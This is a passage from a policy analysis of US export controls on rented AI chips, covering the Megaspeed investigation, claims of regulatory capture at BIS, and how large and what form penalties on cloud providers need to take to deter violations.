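BIS had more power than either company. By June 2025 it had Nvidia's records, an interview with Alice Huang and the results of a site visit, but it took another 17 months to list Megaspeed. BIS could also have sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed and describes its own block as voluntary. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has asked Lutnick for a list of all such letters since January 2025.

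The criminal investigation is one possible reason for the delay. Agencies often pause a civil inquiry to avoid interfering with prosecutors, and a listing can alert a suspect. But Megaspeed had known since at least June 2025 that it was under investigation. BIS also did not need to prove a diversion first, since it eventually based its decision on risk.

Trump's explanation, that Lutnick did not want to upset China, is also plausible. If it is correct, the government also had a conflict of interest, because enforcing the controls could have disrupted its negotiations with China. The committee that added Megaspeed to the list included the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Bessent said that State, Defense and the Treasury had wanted to act for months, so the delay may have depended on Commerce's control of the process. But he was criticising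 another department during a scandal, and the internal records are not public.

Critics also suspect that Nvidia influenced the inquiry. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Teter contacted investigators in August 2025 with the permission of Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS. Teter's testimony supports part of this account. He said he spoke to Kessler about Nvidia's "strange issue" and that Kessler directed him to the enforcement officials, who told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open investigation.

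The officials' reported answer suggests that they resisted the request. There is no public evidence that the contact caused the pause, and the Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". But investigators may reasonably wonder what their superior wants when a company's lawyer contacts them with that superior's approval. Two House Democrats have requested Commerce's communications with Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026). Those records could help show whether the inquiry changed course.

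### How far one unresolved case can be trusted

If prosecutors prove that Megaspeed diverted chips, the delays will look harmful, because Nvidia was still supplying the company while Commerce investigated it. If they find every chip in a lawful place, Nvidia will have given up a large customer and BIS will have listed a company for a danger that never materialised. The available evidence does not show whether Megaspeed diverted chips. Megaspeed is also an unusual provider, with a Chinese origin and a tenant that paid in advance, and its case drew wide attention because of an unrelated personal scandal. The case therefore does not show how often other cloud providers or suppliers fail.

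According to official dates, Nvidia made large sales to Megaspeed for more than a year, then stopped within two months of receiving the government's request for records. Nvidia may have been about to act anyway, but the timing suggests that an official inquiry did more to stop the sales than Nvidia's own checks. BIS, in turn, listed Megaspeed only after other departments and members of Congress had criticised it in public.

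## Regulatory capture: how providers and officials shape the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. Some members of Congress suspect that Nvidia influenced the officials investigating its customer Megaspeed. Technology companies have lobbied heavily over controls on rented chips, and BIS depends on them for much of its information. But the public evidence rarely shows that the companies caused a particular decision. The government has often had its own reasons for doing what they wanted, above all its trade truce with China.

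### What counts as capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they are under, and that it mainly benefits them. A company may have millions of dollars at stake in a rule, while each voter has only a few cents at stake and no reason to read it. Stigler pointed out that companies often want more regulation because it can hold back their competitors. One of his tests used American states' truck weight limits from the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railroads hauled freight too far for trucks to compete.

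Almost every rule benefits some company, so Stigler's theory makes capture easy to suspect. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a collection edited by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, sets a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture has to:

- give a defensible account of the public interest;
- show that policy has shifted away from it and towards what the industry wants;
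- show that the industry deliberately sought the shift, and that its efforts could plausibly have caused it.

Suppose BIS doubles the threshold for rented chips after cloud providers lobby for the change. This would not be capture if the old threshold had caught thousands of harmless customers and almost no dangerous ones, or if the president had ordered the change to secure a trade deal with China.

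For chip controls, the public interest is the most disputed part of the test. People who accept the government's stated aims will see many concessions to industry as harmful to the public, while critics of the controls may think officials were taking good advice when they made them.

### Lobbying over rented chips

AP's *U.S. Government Helped U.S. Firms Sell Tech Used for Surveillance in China* (October 2025) reports four failed attempts in Congress over about a year to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips through American cloud services. More than 100 lobbyists for technology companies and their trade associations tried to influence them, according to disclosure reports.

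This evidence is weaker than it looks because disclosure reports name the bills a lobbyist worked on but often not what the client wanted, so some of the lobbyists may have sought only amendments. Most bills also fail even without much opposition, and only a few in every hundred become law in a typical Congress. Representative Chris Smith, a Republican, does blame the companies' money and influence. Dozens of companies stepped up their lobbying against his 2006 bill to limit their role in Chinese surveillance, and it did not pass. Smith knows how Congress works, but he may be biased because he is explaining the failure of his own bill.

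The Remote Access Security Act is a better test of the companies' influence because the House overwhelmingly supported it. The bill would treat remote access as an export, so BIS could require licences for it and penalise providers that broke the rules. Unlike the November 2026 rule, it would cover data centers inside the United States. Tan notes that an earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. In mid-November, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) still mentioned only its passage in the House. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts.

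The Senate's inaction benefits providers such as Oracle, which reportedly rents chips to ByteDance inside the United States. Tan reports that industry groups have pushed back against the bill, as have foreign governments that don't want American officials regulating their data centers. Senate leaders do not have to explain why they haven't scheduled a vote, and a single senator can block the fast procedure used for uncontroversial bills. Lobbyists therefore need to persuade far fewer people in the Senate than in the House, and outsiders are unlikely to find out whether they did. The November rule may also have made the bill seem less urgent.

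### What BIS learns from the companies

Companies can also influence BIS through the facts they supply. Under the January 2026 rule on sales to China, the seller must certify that the United States has enough of the chip, that the exports will not delay American orders, and that they will not take factory capacity from similar or more advanced chips for American customers. The chipmaker is the main source for most of the figures behind these certifications.

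BIS requires supporting data, but it left its standard estimate for completing a licence application at 29.7 minutes. That is hard to reconcile with an application that must describe the buyer's security procedures and list its remote users. The outside laboratory that checks the chips can also test a sample from each batch instead of every chip.

The November rule also relies on companies' own reports. Companies that use the exemption for American-headquartered firms must file them monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS can compare one month's figures with the next, but it will have few independent figures to check them against.

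Unlike most agencies, BIS can also issue export rules without first publishing a proposal and inviting comments. It did so in January and November. Acting quickly helps because companies could rush shipments out during a long consultation, but it also favors companies that already know the officials. A hyperscaler with a Washington office may be able to argue about a draft, while a small cloud company in Johor sees the rule only when it has to obey it.

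Chip designers and data-center operators know more about their equipment than officials do, so depending on them for information is not in itself capture. To show capture, critics would have to find a case in which companies misled BIS and BIS weakened a rule as a result. Advice from independent engineers could make such cases less likely. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a June 2026 proposal that includes technical advisory committees. These committees could give officials a second opinion if enough members come from outside the industry, but otherwise they could become another place for companies to lobby.

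### Officials who have worked for industry

AP names several people who moved between export control and the companies affected by it. Eric Hirschhorn represented a trade group that lobbied for technology exporters before President Obama put him in charge of the office that administers export controls. Kevin Wolf, an assistant secretary for export controls under Obama, is now a compliance lawyer for industry. Jeanette Chu, who once worked at the US embassy in Beijing, now advises companies on national security and trade.

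Wolf's record shows why a career move is weak evidence of capture. In early 2016 he began to draft a rule to control some surveillance equipment, which an official trying to please future clients would have had little reason to do. The draft failed after colleagues told him it was too complicated. Wolf also worried, as an exporter might, that a broad ban on cameras with facial recognition would "blow up international trade". In Carpenter and Moss's collection, the legal scholar James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators adopt an industry's outlook through shared backgrounds and social ties. Cultural capture is hard to distinguish from officials learning how an industry works.

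None of AP's examples involves a move to or from a cloud provider. Export law is a small field, so BIS would have trouble hiring experts who had never worked for exporters. Banning officials from dealing with their former employers or clients would address the conflict more directly than banning BIS from hiring from industry.

Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports that the finances of Commerce Secretary Lutnick's family are under scrutiny separately from the Megaspeed inquiry. Those finances would be relevant to regulatory capture only if a company had used them to influence a decision about chips.

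### A department that promotes and restricts exports

The Commerce Department has to promote American exports as well as restrict some of them. AP found that for more than a decade the department's export-promotion arm, the Commercial Service, introduced American companies to Chinese security agencies. In 2007 the department charged $35 for a webinar on selling to China's security market while it was enforcing a ban on police equipment that Congress had imposed after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre.

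BIS has a mixed mission, which it describes as advancing national security, foreign policy and economic objectives. Even when it announced the November restrictions, it mentioned a commitment to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology.

There is some evidence that this affects decisions about rented chips. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a New York Times report about Oracle's $7 billion deal with Tencent. When Trump administration officials approached Oracle about cancelling the deal, Kessler, the head of BIS, reportedly said that Lutnick had concerns because cancellation would halt the shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. If the report is accurate, the department responsible for restricting chip exports treated the loss of a large chip sale as a reason not to act.

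The government made Commerce responsible for both promoting and controlling exports, so officials who consider lost sales are doing part of their job, which is not necessarily capture either. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors until Congress split it up in 1974. A separate export-control agency would still face pressure from a president who wanted more exports, but it would not answer to a secretary whose success depends partly on sales.

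### The 25 percent charge

The government also takes a share of some chip sales. In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to China if they gave the government 15 percent of the revenue, according to AP. In December he said Nvidia could sell H200 chips there if the government received 25 percent.

The government then imposed the charge as an import tariff in January 2026. Nvidia's most advanced chips mostly come from factories in Taiwan, and BIS requires a laboratory in the United States to test them before they go to China. The chips therefore enter the United States and incur the tariff. Officials may have chosen an import tariff because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

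The government would collect $2.5 billion on chips with a declared value of $10 billion. A president who has presented the payments as a good deal for taxpayers has a reason to want the sales to continue, although BIS and its staff do not receive the money. The actual sums may be much smaller, given what Tan describes as Beijing's lukewarm response to the H200 offer.

The charge gives the government the opposite incentive for rented chips. Under this arrangement, the government collects 25 percent when a Chinese company buys H200s for a data center in China, but nothing when the company rents them in Malaysia. Closing the rental market could therefore raise revenue. Tan similarly argues that permission to buy a chip is a better diplomatic bargaining tool if Chinese companies cannot rent a more powerful one elsewhere.

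### Who wrote the November rule, and who gains from it

The November rule's exemption for companies headquartered in the United States resembles the kind of regulation Stigler described. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company and an American competitor each order 1,000 chips for data centers in Johor, and the Malaysian company waits four months for a licence. At the rent in Oracle's deal with Tencent, about $14,000 per chip a year, the Malaysian company would miss out on about $4.7 million while its competitor signed up customers. Nvidia has less reason to like this arrangement, because it could lose foreign buyers through delays and refusals.

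But there is also a security argument for the exemption, and no public evidence has emerged that Amazon, Google or Microsoft asked for it.

BIS says it did not write the rule, which its press release describes as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

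BIS gave no reason for the statement, but it dated the release November 15, two days after Treasury Secretary Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for the Megaspeed delay. Commerce may have been irritated, wanted to tell China and the industry whom to blame, or expected a hurried rule to cause problems. These are guesses, and the statement may simply have been an unusually frank description of what happened.

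Other reports suggest that work on the rule began before the Nvidia scandal. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cites two people familiar with the process who said Commerce was completing the rule. An earlier article, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*, indicates work had begun by August 2026. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal, but the scandal can at most have sped it up. Commerce may have finished a draft that came largely from other departments.

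If those departments did overrule BIS, this would fit the theory that BIS was too close to the industry, but it would also show that influence over BIS is not enough to control policy. The exemption for American companies would then have come from the Treasury and the National Security Council, so BIS's relationship with the industry would not explain it.

### Diplomacy, lost markets and intelligence

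As of November 11, 2026, Commerce had added no companies to the Entity List for more than a year, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*. It had held back more than 100 candidates, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. The halt covered every industry, so a wish to protect Nvidia or cloud providers would not easily explain it.

The truce with China better explains the delay in acting against Megaspeed. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies, and China responded with sweeping limits on rare earth exports. Both governments then suspended these measures for a year. Tan notes that China controls 93 percent of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which American defence companies depend. Curi and Caputo's unnamed sources said that Lutnick resisted action against Megaspeed because he feared escalating the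 trade war, which matches Trump's later explanation. The Commerce Department denied the sources' account of a confrontation between Bessent and Lutnick over the delay.

Officials also worry that restrictions will drive foreign data centers to Chinese suppliers. Chipmakers make the same argument. Nvidia, for example, told AP that keeping American chips out of commercial markets only helps foreign competitors. An official might accept this argument because it is true or because Nvidia keeps repeating it. The danger seems limited for now because, as Tan acknowledges, Chinese companies have few AI chips to spare for export. But data centers built over the next five years will have more choice of supplier.

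The government may also have left the rental market open on purpose. Tan suggests that officials wanted to save restrictions on cloud access until China's AI became more threatening, because they could use them only once. His example is INF Tech, a Shanghai company that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. These were enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one.

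Renting to Chinese customers could also help American intelligence agencies, since surveillance law lets them collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. This is a reason to tolerate Chinese customers at Oracle or Microsoft, but a much weaker reason to tolerate them at an independent Indonesian operator, which American agencies cannot compel to hand over information in the same way.

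### When large companies lose or disagree

Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison is a well-known ally of Trump, and Lutnick reportedly had doubts about cancelling Oracle's deal with Tencent, but the company still gave it up under pressure from other officials. Oracle would probably have kept the deal if the largest technology companies controlled export policy.

Cloud providers and chipmakers also want different rules. In 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version of the annual defence bill. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. Nvidia opposed it. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud providers and both Nvidia customers, supported it, Microsoft publicly and Amazon reportedly in private. Because chips were scarce, cloud companies stood to gain if Chinese buyers had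 to wait behind them. Congress left the measure out of the final defence law that December.

A month later, BIS gave cloud companies some of the same protection. Besides requiring certifications about American supply, the January rule limits a chip model's shipments to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. BIS may have added these terms to please cloud companies, to answer critics in Congress, or because it agreed that American buyers should come first.

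These disagreements make it unlikely that one industry has captured BIS as a whole, but Nvidia and the cloud providers could each still get their way on the issues they care about most.

### Applying the test

The table applies Carpenter and Moss's test to the main allegations.

| Allegation | Did policy move away from the public interest? | Did the industry cause it? | Does the claim pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
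| Lobbyists kept Congress from restricting cloud rental | Probably, if the House judged the danger correctly | It lobbied heavily, but its effect is unknown | Not proven |
| Nvidia persuaded the government to reopen chip sales to China | Disputed | It campaigned openly for the sales | Only if the sales harm the public |
| American cloud companies obtained the November exemption | Unclear, since there is a security argument for it | No public evidence | No |
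| Companies brought about the halt in Entity List additions | Probably | Diplomacy is a better explanation | No |
| Nvidia interfered with the Megaspeed inquiry | Yes, if it slowed the inquiry | Its lawyer contacted officials, but the effect is disputed | Not yet |

The allegation about lobbying in Congress will be hard to settle, because senators who quietly block a bill leave few records. The allegation about chip sales depends more on whether those sales slow China's chip industry or strengthen its AI companies, and less on hidden facts.

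Records could settle the Megaspeed allegation, and few people would argue that a supplier should influence an inquiry into its own customer. *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that after Nvidia's general counsel called Kessler, BIS staff had to send all their requests to Nvidia through him. If Commerce's files confirm this and show that the call was the reason, critics will have the evidence of causation that the other allegations lack. Lutnick has agreed to testify on December 10, and senators have prepared to compel him if he does not appear (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*).

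Even then, critics would have proved only a favour to one chipmaker in one investigation. Carpenter and Moss define capture as a consistent or repeated shift towards the industry's interests, so critics would need to find similar favours in other cases. They have not yet documented such a favour to a cloud provider.

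## How large penalties must be, and what form they should take

Even a regulator free of company influence can fail to deter violations if its fines are too small or too rare. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. On this assumption, a fine deters when it exceeds the gain divided by the chance of punishment. If a provider would earn $3 million from an illegal contract and has a one-in-ten chance of punishment, the fine must exceed $30 million to deter it.

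### What the law allows

The Bureau of Industry and Security can impose a civil fine of up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to its *Penalties*. The fixed sum normally rises with inflation each year. It did not rise in 2026 because a lapse in government funding left officials without the necessary price data, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations and go up to $1 million per violation and 20 years in prison.

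Peters (2026), who runs BIS's enforcement arm, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the financial penalties are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He pointed out that the law on arms exports allows about $1.2 million per violation. But for a provider with a big Chinese tenant, the fixed sum matters much less than the multiplier, since twice the value of any contract above $600,000 is already more than $1.2 million.

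### The chance of punishment a provider must face

Suppose an illegal contract brings in revenue R, of which the provider keeps a fraction m as profit. The gain is m × R and the largest civil fine is 2 × R. If p is the chance of punishment, the fine deters when

p × 2R > m × R, or p > m/2.

The revenue cancels out, so the result is the same for a $5 million contract as for a $500 million one. To be deterred, a provider with a 30 percent margin needs to face a chance of more than 15 percent, or about one in seven, of being penalized.

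The provider's margin should be measured as its gain over its next-best option, which may differ from the profit in its accounts. If other customers are waiting for the chips, an illegal tenant might be worth only 5 percent of the contract to the provider, and a 2.5 percent chance of punishment is enough to deter it. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, the provider might gain 80 percent of the revenue, and the chance of punishment has to exceed 40 percent. The same maximum fine can therefore be an adequate deterrent during a chip shortage but too small during a glut.

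Delay also weakens a fine. If a provider's cost of capital is 10 percent a year, a fine paid five years after the profit is worth 62 percent of its face value, which raises the chance of a fine needed to deter a violation from 15 to 24 percent. The formula assumes that the provider can pay, but a neocloud with $100 million in assets has no more to lose from a $1 billion fine than from a $100 million one.

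### Whether the fine depends on the chips or the rent

The meaning of "the value of the transaction" is unclear for rented chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes a licence requirement that applies to the export, reexport or transfer of the chips, so BIS could argue that the transaction's value is the value of the chips. But under the EAR's penalty guidelines, the value of a transaction that leases American items is generally the value of the lease. Selling computing time is not quite a lease, though, because the customer never takes possession of the chips.

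The choice can make a big difference. The table assumes that a provider rents out 800 chips at a 30 percent margin. The rental price of $14,000 per chip per year comes from Oracle's reported deal with Tencent, and the chip price of about $34,000 comes from Megaspeed's customs records.

| Length of rental | Rental income | Chance needed if the fine is twice the rent | Chance needed if the fine is twice the chips' price |
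|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | $2.8 million | 15% | 1.5% |
| One year | $11.2 million | 15% | 6% |
| Five years | $56 million | 15% | 31% |

A fine based on the value of the chips is larger than one based on the rental contract only for rentals shorter than about two years and five months. Chinese companies have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, so basing the fine on the chips would weaken it for some of the most important contracts, and more so as the chips age and lose value. BIS could announce that it will use whichever figure is larger, though a provider might challenge that reading of the statute in court.

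### Fines based on harm

Becker preferred to base fines on the harm an offence causes, divided by the chance of punishment. If a contract earns the provider $10 million in profit and does $200 million of harm to American security, and the chance of punishment is one in ten, the fine would be $2 billion. At a 30 percent margin, the contract brings in about $33 million in revenue, and the legal maximum is about twice that, or $67 million. Even if BIS caught every such provider, the maximum fine would cover only a third of the harm.

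A harm-based fine leaves an offence profitable if the offender gains more than everyone else loses. That can make sense for factory pollution, but BIS already uses licences to decide which rentals are acceptable. Its fines only have to make unlicensed rentals unprofitable, and it can estimate a provider's profit far better than the harm to national security.

One advantage of harm-based fines is that a provider facing a $2 billion fine will spend more looking for front companies than one facing $67 million. But Takáts's model suggests that such a provider might also report or refuse almost everyone. BIS could get more careful checks at less cost by specifying which checks it expects.

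### How likely BIS is to punish a violation

Nobody can calculate the chance that BIS will catch a provider, because undiscovered tenants do not appear in its statistics, but the agency's resources give a rough idea. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the enforcement unit had $122 million, 299 positions and 25 officials stationed overseas. The unit covers all dual-use exports, not just chips. He said it had more cases and leads than it could handle, so a new tip may not lead to a new penalty.

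*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Kamlager-Dove, 2026), which proposes expanding BIS's overseas staff, reports that BIS made more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024. BIS also processed over 45,000 licence applications in 2024, about 32 for every check. The checks are better at finding missing hardware than hidden tenants, because an inspector can identify such tenants only from the operator's customer records.

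Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* lists two other ways cases begin: cargo detentions at ports and whistleblower reports. Port inspections don't help when a data center changes who uses the chips it already has.

Combining these figures with some guesses gives a rough estimate of the chance of punishment. Suppose 200 foreign data centers rent out enough chips to matter, and BIS devotes 70 checks a year to them, 5 percent of its total. Each data center then has a 35 percent chance of a visit each year. If one visit in ten exposes a hidden Chinese tenant, the chance of discovery is 3.5 percent a year, or 16 percent over a five-year lease. BIS must also prove that the provider knew. If it succeeds half the time, the chance of punishment is about 8 percent, well below the 15 percent needed to deter a provider with a 30 percent margin.

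The government has asked Congress to fund 669 enforcement positions in fiscal 2027, including 65 overseas. If checks on data centers increased in proportion to overseas staff, the chance of punishment in this example would rise from 8 to 19 percent. But new funding takes time to have an effect, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) concluded that Commerce should improve its workforce planning.

Congress could also raise the maximum fine. The ECRA Penalty Increase Act would allow fines of $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value, according to the Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025). Deterrence would then require p > m/4, or 7.5 percent at a 30 percent margin, just below the 8 percent in the example. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44 to 0 in April 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *To amend the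 Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2025). Kennedy and Kim proposed the same change in the Senate in *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*. The change would apply only to violations committed after it became law.

Raising the maximum penalty would cost the government almost nothing, whereas more inspections would require more inspectors. But neither change alone would be enough to deter a provider whose chips would otherwise sit idle. At an 80 percent margin, deterrence would require a 40 percent chance of being penalized under the present maximum and a 20 percent chance under the bill.

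Officials have also defended the cost of enforcement by pointing to the fines it brings in. Peters says that the enforcement arm received $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated $192 million in penalties and more than $81 million in forfeitures. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). This argument favours cases against large, wealthy companies. Investigating a small neocloud that serves a dangerous customer might do more for national security but bring in no money.

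### What companies have paid

Kessler says BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. One large settlement can outweigh dozens of small ones, so the increase does not mean companies are 20 times as likely to get caught. The table compares some of the most important export-control settlements since 2021.

| Company | Total paid | Compared with the business involved | Share of the company's annual revenue | Credit for disclosure |
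|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP, 2021 | Over $8 million | About 1.6 times SAP's $5.1 million gain | About 0.03% | Yes |
| Microsoft, 2023 | $3.3 million | 27% of $12.1 million in sales | Under 0.01% | Yes |
| Seagate, 2023 | $300 million | 27% of $1.1 billion in sales | About 4% | No |
| Cadence, 2025 | About $140 million | About 3 times $45 million in sales | About 3% | No, but some for cooperating |
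| Applied Materials, 2026 | $252 million | Twice $126 million in sales | About 1% | No reduction |
| Bosch, 2026 | $36 million | Half of $72 million in sales | Under 0.1% | Avoided prosecution after cooperating |

Of these cases, SAP's most clearly involved cloud services. Between 2010 and 2017, the German software company and its partners sent software and updates to users in Iran more than 20,000 times. Cloud businesses that SAP had bought also let about 2,360 people in Iran use services based in the United States. SAP's own audits had found that these businesses lacked adequate export controls, but for years it let them keep running separately. It eventually disclosed the violations and spent more than $27 million fixing its controls, and prosecutors agreed not to charge it.

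Microsoft's case also involved services from its servers, along with software licences, provided to customers including blacklisted Russian companies and users in Cuba, Iran, Syria and Crimea. Microsoft often sold through intermediaries and did not know who the final customer was, and some employees in Russia appear to have deliberately evaded its screening. It disclosed the violations to the Treasury and BIS. The Treasury could have fined it more than $400 million for the sanctions violations but settled for about $3 million.

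Sanctions cover services as well as goods, so the Treasury could penalise these companies even though BIS did not regard remote access as an export. Neither case involved rented AI chips. The November 2026 rule is too new to have produced any settlements, but BIS has already punished the kind of transfer that the rule depends on. In January 2026, the German engineering company Exyte paid $1.5 million because its Chinese subsidiary had transferred controlled items within China to a factory on the Entity List.

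Seagate sold Huawei more than 7 million hard drives without a licence in 2020 and 2021, after its two main competitors had stopped supplying the company. BIS fined Seagate $300 million, which it estimated was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. By Becker's rule, a fine of twice the profit deters only companies that expect to get caught at least half the time. BIS also let Seagate pay over five years, which made the fine easier to bear.

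BIS has since become much stricter with companies that do not disclose. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty to supplying a Chinese military university that was buying under another name. Applied Materials shipped chipmaking equipment through South Korea to a Chinese company on the Entity List. BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) states that the fine was the legal maximum. According to Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million BIS penalty*, BIS alleged that staff had discussed the risk of losing the Chinese chipmaker SMIC's business if they waited for a licence. A cloud provider with a large Chinese tenant faces the same temptation to put keeping a customer ahead of following export controls.

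BIS may still be catching mainly the easier cases. Kharon, a research company, found that almost every case in a recent series involved SMIC, which has been on the Entity List since 2020. A provider that rents chips to an unknown Singaporean company leaves much less evidence for BIS to find than a supplier whose shipments to a famous Chinese factory generate invoices and customs records.

### High fines with large discounts

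A high fine may discourage a provider from checking its customers, because the checks create evidence against it. To solve this problem, Arlen and Kraakman proposed in 1997 a high fine for companies that do nothing, with large reductions for those that monitor properly, report what they find and cooperate with investigators. A company that did all of this would still pay a smaller fine, because otherwise it would have little reason to avoid risky business in which even good monitoring misses some violations.

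The reductions have to be large. Suppose the full fine is $200 million and officials have a 10 percent chance of catching a provider that keeps no files on its customers. The provider's expected fine is then $20 million. If checking its customers creates records that raise the chance to 25 percent, the expected fine rises to $50 million. To avoid penalising the provider for checking, BIS would have to cut the full fine by at least 60 percent, to $80 million or less.

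A provider needs a larger reduction in the fine to make reporting worthwhile, because reporting replaces a possible fine with a certain one. If the provider finds a front company and stays silent, its expected fine is still $50 million. If it reports, it pays the reduced fine and loses its remaining profit from the tenant, say $20 million. Reporting therefore saves it money only if the reduced fine is below $30 million, a reduction of more than 85 percent.

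The guidelines that BIS issued in 2024 offer smaller guaranteed reductions. They set these upper limits before BIS considers other circumstances:

| | Company disclosed the violation | Company did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violation | Half the transaction's value | The transaction's full value |
| Egregious violation | Half the legal maximum | The legal maximum |

Halving the fine makes disclosure worthwhile only for a company that thinks it is more likely than not to get caught. BIS can effectively offer a larger reduction by treating a disclosed violation as ordinary and a concealed one as egregious, which lowers the maximum fine by three-quarters. In the example, the fine could still reach $50 million. BIS can go lower, but a provider must decide whether to report before it knows what BIS will do.

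Leniency from prosecutors may be worth more than a smaller fine, because BIS can deny a company's export privileges for up to ten years after a conviction. Bosch was the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. Morales (2026) reported in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales* that the company sold controlled goods and software to Huawei between 2020 and 2024. Its fine was half the value of the sales, which matches the guidelines' limit for an ordinary violation that a company disclosed.

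MLex's *Extreme Networks gets first US 'near-miss' deal in illicit Russia exports case* describes the first use of a second level of leniency, for companies that narrowly fail to qualify for full relief. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Higher Penalties, Other Measures Seek to Incentivize Export Compliance* describes an earlier, more lenient policy for less serious violations, under which BIS settled some cases without a fine if the company agreed to measures such as staff training.

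BIS should also keep the penalty reduction for monitoring separate from the one for reporting. Suppose a provider ignores its customers' ownership for years, then hires a new compliance chief who finds and reports a front company. The provider doesn't deserve a reduction for monitoring, but it should still get a large one for reporting. If BIS reduced penalties only for providers with good records, the providers with the most violations to disclose would have little reason to report them.

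### Cutting off a provider that others depend on

BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from any transaction covered by the EAR and bars others from export transactions with it. A temporary denial order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can issue one without first hearing the company's side. A cloud provider under such an order could not import American chips. Unlike a fine, this would hurt even a neocloud with little cash, provided it still wanted to grow.

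BIS often imposes a denial order but suspends it. It suspended Applied Materials' three-year denial of export privileges on the condition that the company pay its fine and complete its audits, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. Seagate's settlement included a five-year suspended order. As with a suspended prison sentence, the company knows in advance what will trigger the punishment.

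In 2018 BIS carried out this threat against the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, but the order was so severe that the government lifted it in less than four months. ZTE had broken an earlier settlement, and in April BIS cut it off from American suppliers. Within a month ZTE had stopped its main operations. President Trump then intervened, and in July BIS lifted the order after ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and agreed to replace its board.

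Cutting off Amazon, Microsoft or Google would be harder still, because their other customers would suffer too. A denial order would leave existing servers running, but it could prevent the company from expanding or replacing equipment abroad. Government agencies, hospitals and banks would need months or years to move their systems elsewhere.

A limit on growth, like TD Bank's asset cap, is easier to carry out than a full cut-off. If a full cut-off would cost a hyperscaler $5 billion but has only a 5 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is $250 million. A freeze on the company's chip imports into one country until it fixed its screening might cost only $2 billion, but with an 80 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is $1.6 billion. The freeze is a stronger deterrent because the company expects BIS to use it.

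BIS could also withdraw a provider's exemption from the five-country licence requirement, if the final version of the November rule gave it that power. An American hyperscaler would then have to wait for licences in Malaysia, as its local competitors do, but its existing customers would keep their service. This penalty would especially suit a company that misused the exemption, because the exemption depends on trusting the company.

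### Monitors and personal liability

An outside monitor makes later violations more likely to be detected, so it can add to deterrence when officials cannot raise the fine. ZTE had to accept a compliance team chosen by BIS for ten years. Applied Materials has a lighter requirement, to conduct several audits and certify its compliance each year, which leaves more of the work to the company. A monitor at a cloud provider could check the ownership files of its largest tenants, which an inspector counting servers would not see. However, monitors start work only after a violation, and BIS needs staff to read their reports and act on them.

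Shareholders bear most of the cost of a corporate fine, and the salesperson who signed the customer may have left before it is imposed. BIS says only that the Applied Materials employees and executives responsible for the illegal shipments no longer work at the company. A provider could make its sales staff more careful by spreading commissions over the length of a contract and stopping the payments if the customer turns out to be a front.

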